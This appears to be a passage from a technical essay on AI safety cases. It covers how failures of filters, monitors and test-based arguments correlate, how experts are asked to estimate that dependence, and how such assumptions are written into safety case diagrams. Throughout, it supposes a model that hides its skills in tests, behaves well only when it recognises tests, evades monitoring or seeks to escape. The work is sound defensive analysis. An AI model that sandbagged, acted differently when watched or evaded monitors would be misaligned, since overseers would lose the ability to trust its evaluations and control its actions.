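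Engineers hoped to avoid such tests by combining several less reliable programs. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three separately written versions run once a second and vote on the result, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the probability that the system fails within an hour is about one in a hundred million. Without assuming independence, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%, so almost all of the claimed reliability comes from that assumption.

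Testing the independence assumption would take too long. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. Engineers who ran the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they took this as proof of independence, they would estimate the system's failure probability at three in ten billion per hour, which is more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can never establish independence for extremely reliable programs, though they can refute it for fairly unreliable ones.

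Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. If the observer knows nothing else about a system that has run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to claim an even chance of a million more must be almost that confident before testing.

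Littlewood and Strigini point out that directly measuring the dependence between versions runs into the same obstacle. Good results in earlier projects help only a little. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and the observer started with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten projects in which separately written versions turned out to be nearly independent would therefore give about 92% confidence that the versions in the eleventh will be too, which is far too low for an aircraft.

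AI developers can run automated tests cheaply. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, so a joint miss rate of one in 10,000 can probably be measured. At that rate, however, about a hundred out of a million attempts to misuse a model would succeed. The strictest targets are still too low to measure. Buhl and colleagues gave the example of a yearly probability of catastrophe below one in ten million. To support that figure by observation alone, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

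### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Researchers have therefore studied joint failure mostly in programs whose failures are frequent enough to count. Knight and Leveson published the best-known experiment in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The two groups didn't communicate. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. On average, a program failed on 0.07% of the inputs. Joint failures were much more frequent than they would be if the programs failed independently, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

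In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and had each one write the program from the original specification. Forty-eight configurations produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

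This comparison understates the dependence, because most of the 115 expected joint failures come from one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. If the 13 programs written in Pascal failed independently, we would expect about three joint failures among them, but Ron and colleagues found 419. The 200 entry tests were unlikely to catch such faults, since a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing all 200.

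Using different agent systems did not reduce shared failures much. Of the 52 pairs of faulty programs from the same system, 34 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs (55%) from different systems. Many of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, the programs used the circle through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

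Combining programs still reduced failures on average. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three and took the majority output. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs per million, and groups failed on 131. But the worst groups failed on 419 per million. If three programs each failed at that rate independently, their majority would be wrong about once in two million inputs.

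The experiment covered only one specification, and each configuration produced one program. It also had two advantages that a developer testing safeguards may lack. The inputs were random, so nobody was searching for ones that defeat several programs, and a trusted reference program supplied the right answer every time.

### Errors that AI models share

A monitor is often a language model itself, so it matters whether language models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models tested on about 14,000 questions, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models tested on another set of about 12,000 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or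 with the same architecture agreed more often, but accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even when they shared neither. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because if the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how similar different models' mistakes are. Their measure corrects for accuracy, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band. The mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

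Both studies therefore suggest that errors grow more alike with capability, at least on multiple-choice questions. But more capable models also make fewer errors, so they may still fail together less often. Suppose two weak models are each wrong 30% of the time with a correlation of 0.2, and two strong ones are each wrong 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.5. Then the weak models are both wrong on 13.2% of questions, and the strong ones on 5.5%. The second strong model is still a less reliable check on the first, because when one strong model is wrong, the other is also wrong 55% of the time, compared with 44% for the weak models.

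More recent models still fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote or other way of choosing among their answers could have solved those. A standard statistical model fitted to the failures of pairs predicted only 2.1%. As in the earlier example with three legs, failures of pairs don't reliably predict failures of larger groups. With only 17 such problems, however, the true rate could be between about 3% and 8%. Chen also reports that an earlier version of the analysis used an unsuitable kind of correlation, predicted 0.16%, and so made the gap look more than ten times larger than it was.

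Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models that graded the same items provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

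The correlation between models' errors can overstate how much they share blind spots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among three models that forecast events, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. But part of that correlation comes from the events, because forecasters who use the same public information will all be surprised by the same unlikely events.

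#### Does a different kind of model help?

Choosing a monitor from another model family may do little to reduce joint errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, November 2026) tested this with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. A joint error occurred when two models both accepted a false claim. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict by training simple classifiers on its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered joint errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

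Better accuracy had a larger effect. When Gorbett and colleagues used the classifiers instead of the models' own yes-or-no answers, joint errors fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, even though the errors were no less correlated.

This may not apply to good safeguards. The models in the study made errors on roughly a fifth of false claims, and at that rate, chance produces about half of the joint errors. If two safeguards each miss only 1% of attempts, nearly all joint misses come from the correlation. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would then reduce joint misses from about 0.37% to 0.27% of attempts, a cut of more than a quarter.

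Two checks that work in different ways may share fewer failures than two models do. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that 1.3% of the AI agent actions that should have been blocked got past both a rule-based check and a model-based check, about the rate expected if the two failed independently. With two model-based checks, 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence.

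### Why more tests may not settle the question

The limit of 3/n applies to attempts drawn at random from those the safeguards will face in use, but attackers don't choose their attempts at random. If the filter and the monitor share a weakness that affects one attempt in 10,000, an attacker who finds it can use it every time. A developer could record how long skilled testers take to find a joint miss. That time is more relevant to such an attacker than a miss rate, but the 3/n limit doesn't apply to it.

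The choice of attempts also affects the measured dependence. Suppose the filter and the monitor each miss 10% of difficult attempts and 0.1% of easy ones, and their misses are independent within each type. If a tenth of the attempts are difficult, each safeguard misses about 1.1% of all attempts, and 0.1% get past both. That is more than eight times what would be expected if their misses were independent overall. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect of varying difficulty. If an attacker makes only difficult attempts, the correlation disappears, but 1% of attempts get past both safeguards, ten times as many as before. A developer therefore can't assume that a correlation measured on one set of attempts will hold for another.

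The format of a test can affect how many joint failures it reveals. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without the multiple-choice options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. The options had hidden many of these joint failures, presumably because when many models guess, at least one will often be right.

#### Who decides what counts as a failure?

To count joint misses, the developer has to recognise them. If it uses another model to do this, that model may fail on the same cases as the safeguards. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. In tests of safeguards, such a judge would tend to overlook the harmful answers that the monitor also missed.

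Results also depend on how the tests are scored. Five conclusions reversed when Yang changed whether a check counts as missing an action that it refers to a human. Chen had to regrade all the answers after finding that the original grading program had understated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

Gorbett and colleagues show how a developer can put a lower bound on two models' joint error rate without any labels. They give each model two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and the developer can count it without knowing which claim is true. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in ten of 100 such pairs, and in six of those ten they also both accept the true claim. The developer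 can then be certain that the joint error rate is at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%.

No such method gives a useful upper limit on the rate of joint errors. When two models both accept a claim and reject its opposite, the result looks the same whether they are both right or both wrong. Without correct labels, a developer can prove that joint errors exist but can't show that they are rare.

More trials don't help either if the model recognises tests and behaves well only during them. Going from 1,000 trials to 30,000 lowers the upper limit by a factor of thirty but doesn't make it any more relevant to real use.

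### One model, no repeated trials

In all of these experiments, two things have many chances to fail together or separately. The filter and the monitor face thousands of attempts, and the programs faced a million inputs. The inability and propensity legs in the invented example do not get repeated chances to fail, because each is a single claim about one model. Testers can run thousands of tasks to investigate each claim, but together those tasks give only one case of the claim being true or false.

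Test results can therefore be misleading. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 capability tasks and 1,000 propensity tasks and finds no correlation between the model's successes on the first set and its misbehaviour on the second. This finding only describes how results vary from task to task. If the model hid its skills throughout the capability tests and behaved well throughout the propensity tests, it would produce no successes and no misbehaviour. The results would then show no correlation, even though both arguments would be wrong.

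A developer could use earlier models as the missing trials, but ten of them would add little. If both legs were never wrong together in those ten, the rule that Littlewood and Strigini use still leaves a probability of one in twelve, or about 8%, that both are wrong for the next model, compared with a worst case of 10% for these two legs without any such record. The developer may also have missed some errors, and a new model may differ from the old ones in ways that matter. Littlewood and Strigini note that even for ordinary software, nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two products are.

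Experiments can, however, provide evidence about a common cause. The developer could train models to have hidden skills and a disposition to escape, then count how often the capability tests and the propensity tests both miss them. This would provide repeated trials of the test methods, though not of the new model itself. If at least one set of tests caught each of 30 such models, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that both sets would miss no more than about one in ten models of this kind. To apply this result to the new model, the developer would have to assume that deliberately trained deception resembles the kind that might arise by accident.

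A developer can investigate in a similar way whether the model recognises tests. In the earlier example, the reviewer gave this a probability of 5%, which led to a 4.6% chance that the inability and propensity legs are both wrong. Suppose the developer compares the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use and finds no difference. If the comparison would reveal a difference 80% of the time when the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour, and never otherwise, the probability that it does so falls from 5% to about 1%. The chance that both legs are wrong then falls to about 1.7%. The reviewer still has to judge whether 80% is realistic, and how likely each leg is to be wrong if the model does recognise tests.

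## Asking experts how strongly the legs depend

Tests cannot settle how likely two legs are to be wrong together, so someone has to judge it. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining such judgements as probabilities. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (2017), by Werner, Bedford and colleagues, reviews research on using elicitation to assess dependence. They treat dependence as a property of a person's beliefs, so two experts who know different things can disagree about whether the legs are dependent without either reasoning badly.

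### Four ways to ask

In the invented example, the inability leg has 10% doubt and the safeguard leg has 5%. A developer could use at least four formats to ask an expert how strongly the two legs depend on each other.

| Format | Question | Answer if the legs are independent | Answer if the joint doubt is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | If the safeguard leg proved wrong, how likely is it that the inability leg is wrong too? | 10% | 40% |
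| Joint probability | How likely is it that both legs are wrong? | 0.5% | 2% |
| Correlation | What is the correlation between errors in the two legs? | 0 | 0.23 |
| Verbal scale | How strongly does the inability leg depend on the safeguard leg? | "Zero" | Between "medium" and "high" |

The answers in the last column all express the same belief, but they don't sound equally serious. A correlation of 0.23 sounds weak, while it sounds serious that the inability leg's chance of being wrong rises from 10% to 40% if the safeguard leg is wrong. An expert who offers 0.5 as a moderate-sounding correlation implies that the inability leg is wrong in 75% of the cases where the safeguard leg is. The correlation between these two doubts cannot exceed 0.69.

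The verbal scale comes from THERP, a method that Swain and Guttmann published in 1983 for estimating human error. If a person has a probability p of getting a task wrong, the probability after an error on a related task is

(1 + Kp) / (K + 1),

where K is 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium, 1 for high and 0 for complete dependence. Applied to the inability leg, "low" raises the doubt from 10% to 14.5%, "medium" to 23% and "high" to 55%. The effect is much larger when the original doubt is small. With a doubt of 0.1%, even "low" dependence raises it to 5.1%. An expert who picks a word from such a scale should see the number that goes with it, because "low" may not mean a fiftyfold increase to them.

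### Which format people answer best

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six formats for asking about dependence in two experiments. MBA students with basic training in statistics judged the dependence between pairs of quantities for which data could provide the correct answer, such as people's height and weight, or the price of a share and a stock index.

To compare answers given in different formats, an analyst has to convert them to a common scale. Suppose a student thinks a man of above-median height has a two-in-three chance of being above median weight. If height and weight follow a joint normal distribution (the two-dimensional bell curve), that answer corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

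Asking for the correlation directly gave the most accurate results, and the students found it easier than the alternatives. Asking for joint probabilities gave the least accurate results, which often implied correlations outside the possible range. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth of the six methods for accuracy and were among the worst for consistency. A seven-point verbal scale, from "very strong negative" to "very strong positive", did well. So did asking how likely it is that the taller of two people drawn at random is also the heavier.

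Later results are less clear. Werner and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Morales Nápoles, Hanea and Worm, in which 14 experts with statistical training judged how sulphur dioxide emissions and fine particles in the air were related in Alabama. One group gave correlations and the other gave conditional probabilities. The three most accurate experts had all given correlations, but when the researchers averaged performance by format and by version of the model, the experts who gave conditional probabilities did better. The versions may have differed in difficulty, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion. Gokhale and Press had already concluded in 1982 that even trained statisticians have trouble estimating correlations from a scatterplot.

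An experiment by Zagorecki and Druzdzel in 2004 may be more relevant to safety cases, because it was about causes. Participants used a simulation of an imaginary rock that could show anti-gravity, switching three possible causes on and off to see the results. They then estimated the probability of anti-gravity. Their estimates were least accurate when they were asked about combinations of causes, and better when they were asked about the effect of one cause while the other known causes were absent. A developer could copy the second format by asking experts how likely the inability leg is to be wrong if the model recognises tests but there is no other problem, then repeating the question for each other common cause on its list.

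The success of asking experts directly for correlations may not carry over far to safety arguments. The students had seen thousands of people of various heights and weights, but nobody has seen thousands of models and learned whether the inability leg was right for each. Correlations between height and weight can also take almost any value, whereas those between two rarely false claims are confined to a narrow range that few experts could work out in their heads. A conditional probability at least describes a situation an expert can imagine, in which the safeguards have just failed and the expert judges what else to believe about the model. In the 53 case studies that Werner and colleagues collected, mostly from environmental science, infrastructure and energy, studies using the most common type of model usually asked for conditional probabilities or used verbal scales.

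The developer can use more than one question format. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging correlation estimates across more experts or more methods improved accuracy, although each addition helped less than the one before. Asking the same expert twice in different formats takes little extra effort, and a large gap between the answers is a sign that the expert has misunderstood one of the questions.

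### A joint doubt from three answers

For all three legs of the example, the developer can ask a chain of conditional questions. An expert answers as follows.

- The safeguard leg is wrong with a probability of 5%.
- If it is, the inability leg is wrong with a probability of 40%.
- If both are, the propensity leg is wrong with a probability of 50%.

The joint doubt is

0.05 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1%.

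This is ten times the figure for independent legs and a fifth of the worst case. The multiplication allows for dependence, but its weak point is the last question, where the expert has to imagine two failures at once. Werner and colleagues report that experts grew more worried about such questions as the number of conditions increased.

The 40% needs an explanation, and the expert can build it up from reasons. Suppose, as before, that a technician's possible mistake in setting up the isolation accounts for two of the five percentage points of doubt about the safeguard leg. After such a mistake, the inability leg would still be wrong with a probability of 10%. The other three points come from the chance that the model is better at evading monitoring than anyone thinks, in which case the expert considers the inability leg 60% likely to be wrong. The average over the five points is

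(2 × 10% + 3 × 60%) / 5 = 40%.

A reviewer who objects to the 40% can now object to something specific, such as the split between technician and model.

#### Checking the answers against each other

The probability that both the safeguard and inability legs are wrong must be the same whichever leg the expert considers first. Suppose the expert gives the safeguard leg a 5% chance of being wrong, and the inability leg a 40% chance of being wrong if the safeguard leg is wrong. The probability that both are wrong is then 2%. If the expert also gives the inability leg a 10% chance of being wrong overall, the safeguard leg must be wrong in 20% of those cases, because 20% of 10% is also 2%.

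Many people would say 40% for the reverse question too, an error psychologists call "confusion of the inverse". Answering 40% both times would make the joint doubt for the two legs 4% when calculated one way and 2% when calculated the other, so the expert has to revise something. They could lower the reverse answer to 20% or raise the original one to 80%. They could also keep both answers and raise their doubt about the safeguard leg to match their doubt about the inability leg, since the two conditional probabilities are equal only if the two doubts are. The person running the elicitation shouldn't make this choice for them, but should ask what they had in mind each time. The expert may have pictured a careless technician when the safeguards failed first, and a brilliant hacker when the inability leg failed first.

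The answer to the reverse question cannot exceed 50%, because the safeguard leg is only half as likely to be wrong as the inability leg.

Another check is on how often experts think the inability leg is wrong when the safeguards work. If it is wrong in 40% of the cases where the safeguard leg fails, it must be wrong in about 8.4% of the other cases for the overall doubt about it to be 10%. Experts who keep 10% for those other cases have raised their overall doubt to 11.5%, probably without noticing.

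Moskowitz and Sarin found in 1983 that people gave much more consistent conditional probabilities when they could see a table of the joint probabilities. For two legs, such a table has only four cells.

| | Inability leg right | Inability leg wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard leg right | 87% | 8% | 95% |
| Safeguard leg wrong | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Total | 90% | 10% | 100% |

Consistent answers can still be wrong. An expert who mistakenly thinks the legs are independent and answers 10% and 5% passes all of these checks.

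### Scoring experts and combining their answers

Experts differ, so a developer who asks several of them needs a way to combine their answers. The simplest is to take the average. Roger Cooke, who co-wrote the 2017 review, has a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The experts also answer "seed" questions, to which the organiser knows the answers and they don't. For each one, they might give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. Over twenty such questions, about two true values should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. If nine do, the expert is overconfident and gets little or no weight. The method also rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by giving enormous ones.

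In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. The aim is to let them learn from each other without the most senior or most talkative person deciding the result. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues) compares five procedures for healthcare decisions, including Cooke's method and a modified Delphi. In another of the five, experts give private estimates before and after a discussion.

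All this is much better established for single quantities than for dependence. In their 2017 review, Werner and colleagues knew of only one score for judgements of dependence, which Morales Nápoles and Worm had introduced in 2013. It measures how close the expert's pattern of dependence is to one calculated from data. A perfect match scores 1, and the score falls to 0 if, for example, the expert sees a perfect relationship where none exists. In a test on the amount and duration of rainfall, combining the experts' judgements with weights based on this score gave better results than the individual experts did. The experts with the best scores for single quantities were not the ones with the best scores for dependence, so a good record on ordinary forecasts doesn't guarantee good judgements of dependence.

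More than a third of the case studies in the review don't explain how the researchers combined the experts' answers, and many studies of elicitation used students as the experts.

Seed questions about dependence between safety legs would require past models for which people later learned which legs were wrong, and there are hardly any. The closest substitute is probably to ask about joint failures of filters and monitors. Before testing the two safeguards together, a developer could ask its experts how often both will miss the same attempt, then compare their answers with the count. Accurate answers would show that the experts have some sense of how often both safeguards fail together, but not necessarily of what else would be wrong if a model turned out to be deceptive.

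#### How averaging creates dependence

Averaging experts' doubts can make alternative legs dependent in the pooled estimate, even when each expert thinks they are independent. Suppose an optimist gives the inability leg 4% doubt and the safeguard leg 2%, while a pessimist gives them 16% and 8%. Both think the legs are independent. Their average doubts are the 10% and 5% used earlier, whose product is 0.5%. But the optimist's joint doubt is 0.08% and the pessimist's is 1.28%, which average 0.68%.

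The averaged opinion therefore contains a dependence that neither expert believes in. Some theorists consider this a defect of averaging. Werner and colleagues don't think it rules the method out, provided that experts record structural judgements, such as which facts influence which, separately from the numbers. In this example the extra dependence is arguably reasonable. A reviewer who doesn't know which expert to trust should take a failure of the safeguard leg as evidence that the pessimist is right, and so become more doubtful about the inability leg too. Multiplying the averaged doubts would discard that information.

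### A panel of language models

Experts are expensive and their answers are hard to reproduce. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* therefore tries out a Delphi panel made up of 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, instead of humans. The researchers assigned the copies 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst, and used a setting that makes the model's answers more varied. After each round, every member received a summary of the others' responses. The panel stopped when the spread of its estimates, measured by standard deviation, fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. Members whose estimates changed less from round to round got more weight in the final average.

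The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and all since resolved. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, even though the humans' final forecasts could draw on more than six months of additional news. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, though this result was just short of conventional statistical significance.

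This is a modest success. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the humans, which can improve calibration without adding insight. If 35 of the 100 events had happened, a forecaster who said 35% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have shown which events were more likely.

The researchers then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in the cyber inability template were to be sustained. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. These included the defeaters that serious attacks may stay undisclosed (69%) and that aggregated test scores miss real capabilities (68%). The panel gave 19% to the eighth, that the model schemes and gets around the fine-tuning used in its tests. The standard deviations over ten repetitions were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

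Such stability shows that the procedure is reproducible, but it is little evidence of accuracy, since 50 copies of one model share its training data and its mistakes whatever job titles they receive. Giving extra weight to members who stick to their estimates may also reward stubbornness. Unlike the Metaculus questions, the questions about defeaters have no recorded outcomes to check the answers against.

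The panel considered each defeater separately, so its answers don't show how the defeaters depend on each other. If the eight defeaters were independent, the probability that none of them is sustained would be about 0.03%, but if they tended to hold or fail together, it could be as high as 27%. A developer could ask the same panel conditional questions with little extra effort, although a good record on single events would not show that the panel's conditional answers are reliable.

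### How far safety researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports a rare measurement of how consistently AI safety researchers judge work in their field. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals for safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each proposal, four of them gave scores alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. This let Baig and colleagues check whether a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the pair that was not part of that researcher's discussion.

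Before the discussions, they matched 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Afterwards, they matched 68% of the time when the researcher reported strong confidence, based on 65 comparisons, but only 49% of the time across all levels of confidence. The combination of discussion and strong confidence seems to have helped, since researchers who were still strongly confident after hearing objections were more likely to agree with outsiders. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

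From the strong-confidence judgements, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. A more common measure of agreement gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did about as well as chance. They also found that reversing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

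These results are evidence against replacing human experts with a panel of models, at least for now. They also raise doubts about human panels, because if experienced researchers hardly agree on which of two typical proposals is better, their estimates of something as unfamiliar as the 40% in the example will presumably vary widely too. But choosing between research proposals depends on taste as well as fact, and nobody in the study had to estimate a probability, let alone a conditional one. Experts who agree may also be wrong, because people with similar training can make the same mistake.

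### Are the numbers spurious?

Some safety engineers think that nobody should calculate with such figures at all. Graydon and Holloway made this case in 2017 in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, which examined published methods for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves. Proponents had usually supported their methods with an example that gave a plausible result, and seldom with an experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway constructed other examples that gave implausible results, and concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

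This criticism applies less to the chain of conditional probabilities than to many of those methods, because multiplying the three answers follows a rule of probability and can't itself produce an implausible result. The problem is the answers, because nobody has shown that experts can estimate how likely an inability leg is to be wrong when a safeguard leg has failed. A company board may also mistake an exact-looking 1% for a measurement.

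Experts also have a long record of overconfidence, even in physics. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared historical estimates of constants with later, more precise values and found that physicists had regularly understated their errors. In 1941, the recommended value for the speed of light was 299,776 km/s, with a stated uncertainty of 4 km/s. The modern value is about 16 km/s higher. Several measurements from the preceding years had agreed on the low figure, so consulting more physicists would not have helped.

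AI safety experts get far less feedback than physicists do, and multiplying their answers together compounds any overconfidence. If each of the three probabilities in the example should have been twice as high, the joint doubt would be 8% instead of 1%.

#### Ranges and sensitivity

A partial solution is to ask experts for ranges, then vary one answer across its range while holding the others at their central values, and see how much the result changes.

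| Answer | Central value | Range | Joint doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard leg wrong | 5% | 4–7% | 0.8–1.4% |
| Inability leg wrong, given that | 40% | 10–80% | 0.25–2.0% |
| Propensity leg wrong, given both | 50% | 30–70% | 0.6–1.4% |

The second answer matters most, so the developer should spend its next week on that question, perhaps by having a new red team try to bring out skills that the capability tests missed. The joint doubt is 0.12% if all three answers are at the bottom of their ranges and 3.9% if all three are at the top. That range is nearly as wide as the gap between independence and the worst case, so the developer should report that the experts narrowed the gap only slightly.

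Even so, the wide range may be enough for a decision. The case fails at both ends of the range if the acceptable risk is 0.1%, and passes at both ends if it is 5%. The exact figure matters only for limits within the range, such as the 1% target, which the central values only just meet.

#### When all the experts think alike

Ranges don't help if every expert has the same misconception, because then all the ranges will be in the wrong place. Suppose that the experts' errors have equal variance and a correlation of r with each other. A panel of n experts is then worth as much as

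n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

experts whose errors are unrelated. With r = 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8, and no panel of any size is worth more than two. AI safety is a small field in which people read the same papers and often train in the same programmes, so a high correlation is quite possible. A panel from one company would probably be worse. Inviting a security engineer who has never worked on language models may add more than inviting five more alignment researchers, even if the engineer knows less about the model.

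Such overlap is easier to spot when experts give reasons before numbers. Working alone, each expert writes down how the safeguard leg might turn out to be wrong and what that would imply about the model's skills and intentions, before giving a probability. Suppose nine out of ten experts write that the model could not have hidden its skills because it showed no sign of recognising the tests. Their probabilities alone would have looked like a strong consensus, but all nine rely on the same argument, so the developer should look for someone who disputes it.

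## Writing dependence assumptions so that reviewers can check them

An expert's reasons for a probability help a reviewer only if the developer writes them into the safety case. Evidence for a single leg goes directly under that leg, but a statement about how two legs are related has no obvious place, so the developer can easily leave it out.

### Where the claim goes in a diagram

Safety engineers mostly draw their arguments in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s, each claim is a "goal" in a rectangle. A parallelogram below the goal states the strategy for supporting it, subgoals appear below the strategy, and circles at the bottom hold the evidence. Ovals at the side hold assumptions. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), an argument node connects each claim to the smaller claims or evidence below it and states why they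 are enough to support it.

In either notation, the invented example would have the claim about copying weights at the top and the three legs below it. The diagram would look much the same whether the legs were alternatives or all required. Readers usually assume that everything below a claim is necessary, so the author has to state in the strategy or argument node that any one leg is enough.

A GSN author could put "these legs share no common cause" in an assumption oval. This is the easiest option and the worst, because an assumption needs no evidence. If the author makes the claim a goal instead, it needs its own support, and a reviewer will notice if there is nothing below it.

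Assurance 2.0, a stricter method that Bloomfield and John Rushby built on CAE, requires each step to have a "side-claim" that states why the step is valid. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests a "confidence-building block" for when two lines of support together give more confidence than either does alone. The safety case's author would have to argue in the side-claim that the two lines rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. This makes the side-claim the natural place for a statement about dependence.

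A side-claim that limits the dependence is easier to defend and to check than "no common cause". An example is "if the safeguard leg is wrong, the probability that the inability leg is also wrong is at most 20%". "No common cause" is almost certainly false when both legs concern the same model. It also leads to odd results, because the usual calculations in Assurance 2.0 treat a side-claim as necessary to the argument. If a reviewer has 10% doubt about "no common cause", the calculated doubt about the top claim is at least 10%, although the safeguard leg alone leaves only 5%.

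Assessors using Assurance 2.0 may also adjust a calculated confidence by a factor, or override it. They could do this to allow for dependence, but *Assessing confidence* calls such adjustments ad hoc and subjective and recommends that assessors at least justify them. A reviewer who sees only a lower number can't tell whether the assessor was worried about a shared test environment or a shared team.

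### Defeaters that depend on each other

Authors using Assurance 2.0 also list defeaters and investigate each one. They can set aside a defeater if they refute it, but if they confirm it, they have to change the system or the argument. They may accept some minor doubts as residual. Until they have dealt with a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported.

When a claim rests on alternative legs, the effect of a defeater depends on where the author attaches it. Suppose someone suspects that the simulated server blocked all outgoing connections during testing. If the author attaches this defeater to the inability leg, the other two legs still seem to support the top claim. If the author instead attaches it to the step that joins the legs, the top claim loses its support until someone checks the server.

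*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* shows how easily a list of defeaters can hide a common cause. It describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots. RobotCorp's safety case lists 18 defeaters, each assigned to the part of the argument it affects. Two concern dependence. One is that four properties the case treats as jointly sufficient could share a failure mode, and the other is that two inability claims rest on the same kind of test. Both are rated "high" severity and are still open.

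A third listed defeater is that the model could recognise tests and adjust its behaviour. The paper rates this as serious for the inability argument and "inapplicable" to the controls. The second rating is right only if the controls don't rely on how the model behaved in tests. If RobotCorp had tuned its monitoring on that behaviour, the same defeater would affect both parts of the case.

#### Four types of dependence

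*Assessing confidence* also proposes a score for deciding which defeater to investigate first. With equal weights, it is

priority = (probability that the defeater is confirmed + confidence gained by refuting it) / effort.

The paper applies this to two defeaters from the cyber safety case, with made-up values. The first is that new kinds of attack can go undetected for weeks, and it scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. The second is that managers under pressure to keep the system online may ignore the shutdown procedure. It scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85, so the team would investigate the first defeater before the second.

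The score assumes that defeaters are independent. Barrett et al. acknowledge that defeaters may well not be independent in frontier AI, and give four ways one defeater could depend on another. The examples in the table apply these to the programming agent.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | One defeater is more likely to be true if another is | If the model hides its skills in tests, it is more likely that it also behaves well only in tests |
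| Effort | Investigating one also provides evidence about another | Comparing tests with real use bears on both of those defeaters |
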